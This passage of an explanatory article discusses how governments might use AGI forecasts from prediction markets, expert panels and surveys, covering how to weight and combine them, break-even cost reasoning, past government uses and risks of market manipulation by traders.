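Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, and not to build a plan around one date. (Language models drafted most of their RAND report, which the researchers directed, checked and revised.) Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the researchers recommend treating early AGI the same way. They consider the general shift towards earlier dates a robust signal and any specific date a weak one.

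The report also recommends different timing for different policies. Security measures should start when a laboratory shows that a model has a dangerous ability, before the model goes on sale. Research funding should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers can wait until job losses are visible, but governments must start preparing earlier because it takes years to pass the laws and build the systems that deliver it.

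Officials would also agree in advance on events that would make them reconsider. The report's examples are AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues warn against turning these into automatic "trip wires", because people dispute what a threshold means once AI reaches it. For example, METR estimated this autumn that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the recent increase in Anthropic's pace, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the research AI has automated.

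Supporters of prediction markets want prices to play a larger part in policy. Hanson proposed a system called futarchy, in which voters choose the goals and betting market prices are used to judge which policies would achieve them. The Tony Blair Institute has suggested that governments could use markets to choose between policies, for example on masks in March 2020.

Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* makes the strongest case for prediction markets on AI. Retraining a bookkeeper takes years, so a government needs to know which jobs will still exist when the course ends, and few people have a financial reason to work that out. The article proposes contracts on AI benchmarks and on employment and wages in each occupation one, two and five years ahead. Official US statistics would settle the employment and wage contracts. AI laboratories, technology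 companies and donors would pay people to post orders so that others always had someone to trade with, but the traders would still risk their own money.

This proposal is more modest than relying on today's AGI prices. Its longest contract runs for five years. The article calls Polymarket's current AI questions too coarse to help forecast economic effects, and admits that nobody knows how much sponsorship would be enough. A Metaculus employee commented that the site already runs a tournament on jobs and wages with $35,000 in prizes, so officials don't have to wait for the new markets.

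The sceptics' main case is about human extinction. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a probability alone isn't one. Forecasters can justify a number with similar past events, a reliable theory, or their own record. Insurers can use past accidents, for example, and astronomers can estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from small ones. Forecasts of extinction by AI, they argue, have none of these justifications.

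A good forecasting record doesn't show that someone can forecast very rare events accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for Brier scores to show reliably that the other is better.

That argument is weaker against AGI forecasts, which mostly fall between 10% and 90%, a range where a few hundred independent questions can expose a bad forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, but they object that AGI questions use definitions that are too weak. They agree with the 96% chance Metaculus users gave to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question is about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

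AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that a company's claim to have built AGI should not change what policymakers do. AI affects the economy only as people adopt it, which the essay predicts will take decades. If that is right, policymakers could learn little about jobs from even a perfect forecast of AGI. The essay makes an exception for AI that speeds up its own development, and calls for early warning systems for it. METR's estimate suggests that this exception already matters.

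One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would probably increase it.

Despite their differences, people who hold these positions all value forecasts of measurable events in the next few years, and none would have officials plan around the AGI date that today's contracts imply.

### Which source to trust for which question

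The weights in this table are judgements, because nobody has scored all the sources on the same AI questions.

| Type of question | Example | Source that deserves most weight | Weight for the market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles within a year, clear criteria | A company's revenue on a set date | An active market and recent scored forecasts, about equally | About half |
| Settles within a year, vague criteria | Whether a company will "achieve AGI" | Scored forecasters who answer a clearer version | None, unless the contract's rules match the question |
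| Settles in several years | AGI by 2035 | A standing panel with a fixed definition | About a tenth |

For short-term, clearly defined questions, policymakers could reasonably start by giving equal weight to market prices and well-processed stated forecasts. In experiments on geopolitical forecasting, neither was consistently more accurate, and averaging the two worked better than using the market price alone.

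A large trading volume isn't a good reason to give markets more than half the weight. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) examined 6,797 Kalshi and Polymarket markets on subjects of possible public importance. Higher volume was associated with better accuracy only in the markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the total. The study also found the AI markets too poor to help anyone choose a policy. Many are bets on which model will be best that week, as decided by users' votes. The study's author runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in showing that markets are weak, but the weekly contracts are easy to check.

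Officials should also compare any benchmark forecast with the recent trend. Most scored forecasters have expected progress to slow down, and it usually hasn't.

When a market's question is vague, its price partly reflects how traders expect a company or a judge to use a word. Kalshi's AGI contracts, for instance, depend on an announcement. It is better to give scored forecasters several clear questions instead, such as whether AI will complete week-long software tasks four times out of five by a certain date.

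The market's main weakness on long-dated questions is that traders must wait years to be paid, so they have little reason to correct even large errors. Forecasters on a panel such as LEAP don't have to tie up money, they all answer using the same definition, and others can check their near-term forecasts. Those forecasts have underestimated AI's abilities, so the panel's dates may be too late. Surveys of AI researchers have more respondents, but the published date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from 2023 and depends heavily on how the question was worded.

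A change in several sources at once is more informative than a change in one. Manifold's and Metaculus's dates for AGI moved in opposite directions in the first half of 2026, so an official who followed only one could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Combining forecasts that disagree

A common way to combine probabilities is to average their log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it will happen divided by the probability that it won't, so a probability of 60% gives odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it.

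combined log-odds = Σ wᵢ × ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

Here pᵢ is the probability from source i and wᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the result is L, the combined probability is 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

The table combines three invented forecasts of AGI by 2035, first with equal weights and then with weights that suit a long-dated question.

| Source | Probability | Log-odds | Equal weights | Long-dated weights |
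|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 60% | 0.41 | 33.3% | 10% |
| Panel | 20% | −1.39 | 33.3% | 60% |
| Survey | 30% | −0.85 | 33.3% | 30% |
| Combined log-odds | | | −0.61 | −1.05 |
| Combined probability | | | 35% | 26% |

Plain averages would give almost the same results, 37% and 27%. The methods differ more when one source is close to 0% or 100%, because log-odds treat a fall from 2% to 1% as a large change. If the market price were 1% instead of 60%, equal weights would give 9% with log-odds and 17% with a plain average. This sensitivity is useful when an extreme estimate reflects real information, but a thin market can reach 1% by accident. Officials could guard against this by treating any price below, say, 3% as 3%.

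Combining sources also makes sense only if they forecast the same event by the same date. In June 2026 Kalshi's traders put a 71% chance on some company announcing AGI before 2030, while the LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. No weighted average of those two figures would be a meaningful probability. And if the LEAP experts had looked at the market price before answering, combining the two sources would count that price twice.

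### When a better forecast changes nothing

Whether 35% or 26% is the better figure may not matter. Suppose a government can prepare an emergency plan now for $2 billion. If AGI arrives by 2035 and there is no plan, the country loses $20 billion that the plan would have saved. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the $2 billion is wasted. Preparing is worthwhile on average if the probability is above the break-even point:

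break-even probability = cost of preparing / loss that preparing would prevent

Suppose a plan costs $2 billion and would save $20 billion if AGI arrives. The plan is worth funding if the probability of AGI is above 10%. At a 20% probability, it saves $4 billion on average, and at 35% it saves $7 billion. Both are more than it costs, so a new forecast that raised the probability from 20% to 35% would not change the decision.

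The next table adds other invented measures, each of which would prevent the same $20 billion loss.

| Measure | Cost | Break-even probability | Average net gain at 20% | Average net gain at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | $1 billion | 5% | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Emergency plan | $2 billion | 10% | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Large retraining programme | $6 billion | 30% | −$2 billion | $1 billion |
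| Long halt to AI development | $12 billion | 60% | −$8 billion | −$5 billion |

Only the decision on retraining depends on which forecast is right. Officials can therefore work out the break-even probability first, and spend time on the forecast only if some credible sources give a higher probability and others a lower one.

The cost of a policy includes the harm it does as well as its budget. Sarma and colleagues list harms from acting too early, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow and research that never happens. If the emergency plan caused $8 billion of such harm, its break-even point would rise to 50%. If it cost only its $2 billion budget but prevented half the loss, the break-even point would be 20%. But the report notes that expertise and testing capacity are useful whenever AGI arrives, so less of the money spent on them is wasted if it arrives late. Officials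 can also wait a year for more information, which makes most sense for expensive measures that they could carry out quickly.

The method does not work when the possible loss is very large. If the plan would prevent a loss of $20 trillion, it is worthwhile at a probability of 0.01%, and no forecaster's record can distinguish 0.01% from zero. The decision then depends almost entirely on the estimate of the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward justifies belief in God.

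*AI Risk timelines* (2026), an online post, argues that governments should plan around the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, rather than the median date. In the 2023 survey, the two dates for HLMI were 20 years apart. But 10% is the right threshold only for measures that become worthwhile at that probability, such as the emergency plan in the example. The post calls for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI, mainly on the grounds that such AI would kill everyone.

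### How governments have used AI forecasts

In May 2025 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told a budget conference that the EU had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year" (The National, 2025). More than 70 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). Their letter said the Commission had relied on remarks by the heads of OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic, which reflect commercial interests (CADE, *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*).

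By November, more than 200 people had signed. *AI hype is steering EU policy off course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) argued that the same speculation had shaped the Commission's AI Continent plan.

Von der Leyen's forecast looks better now because AI can complete much longer software tasks. But there is no agreed test for "approach human reasoning", and a forecast from people who sell AI needs an independent check even if it later proves right. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, 2025) proposed something closer to an independent check, a technical report on AGI for the European Council that would state its uncertainty openly and take no more than about six months.

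The US Congress required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by April 2026 to analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to AGI. The requirement is in section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The deputy secretary of defence must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

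Lawfare says the committee's job includes forecasting AI development, but the section names no survey, panel or market for the committee to use. The section also does not define AGI, so DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) used IBM's definition to explain the bill. The committee could therefore choose a definition that brings its AGI forecast forward or pushes it back by decades.

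Governments have experimented with crowd forecasts on other subjects. The CIA, other US agencies and British intelligence analysts have all tried internal prediction markets, but Asterisk reports that the trials were small. In 2021 Kalshi opened weekly markets on Covid cases and vaccinations. They attracted about $8,000 each, and no hospital system or disease agency seems to have adopted them. Metaculus has published thousands of forecasts over more than ten years with little effect on institutions, according to its former chief technology officer, who wrote the Asterisk article.

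Sarma and colleagues suggest that one reason is that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions, in which forecasters estimate what will happen if the government acts and what will happen if it doesn't. Metaculus has tried these, but institutions haven't adopted them, and forecasters find them technically difficult.

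### When a price decides policy

None of these governments acted on the price of an AGI contract, so few people have had much to gain from distorting one. That would change if a government promised to start a $2 billion programme once the price passed 30%. In June 2026 traders on Polymarket's contract about OpenAI announcing AGI had only $9,139 to trade against. A company that expected to earn $50 million from the programme could lose that sum 5,000 times while pushing the price up and still profit. Companies that feared new rules would have a reason to push the price down.

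Giving the market a small weight limits how much a manipulated price can distort the combined probability. If someone pushed the market price in the earlier example from 60% to 80%, the combined probability would rise from 35% to 43% with equal weights, but only from 26% to 28% with the long-dated weights. Officials could also average the price over several weeks, though a five-point push on Manifold was still visible after 60 days. A stronger safeguard is to act only when the panel's forecast has moved as well.

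Empiricrafting recommends contracts on large official statistics because no trader can change how many people work in a major occupation. A trader can still push the price, though sponsorship would make this more expensive by bringing more money into the market. But Empiricrafting's hoped-for sponsors include AI laboratories, which could influence which questions get a market. One trader also warned in a comment that a few sponsors with similar views could produce a confident price that contains little new information.

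RAND's triggers have a similar weakness. Only the laboratories know how much of their research is done by AI, and Empiricrafting would reject any contract that depends on one company's voluntary disclosure. Sarma and colleagues recommend that the laboratories track this share themselves, because outsiders' estimates would be far less reliable, and record it in standard formats so that they could pass the data on if needed. But they add that companies may withhold the data for fear of competitors and regulators.

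Relying on a price can also change the outcome it predicts, even if nobody cheats. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, a forecast of progress in computer chips that manufacturers adopted as a schedule. A promise to act can have the opposite effect. Suppose a government says it will halt AI development if the price of an AGI contract passes 50%. Traders who believe this know that a halt would make AGI much less likely, so they have a reason to sell before the price reaches 50%. The price could then stay at 49% however fast AI was advancing, and the government would never act.
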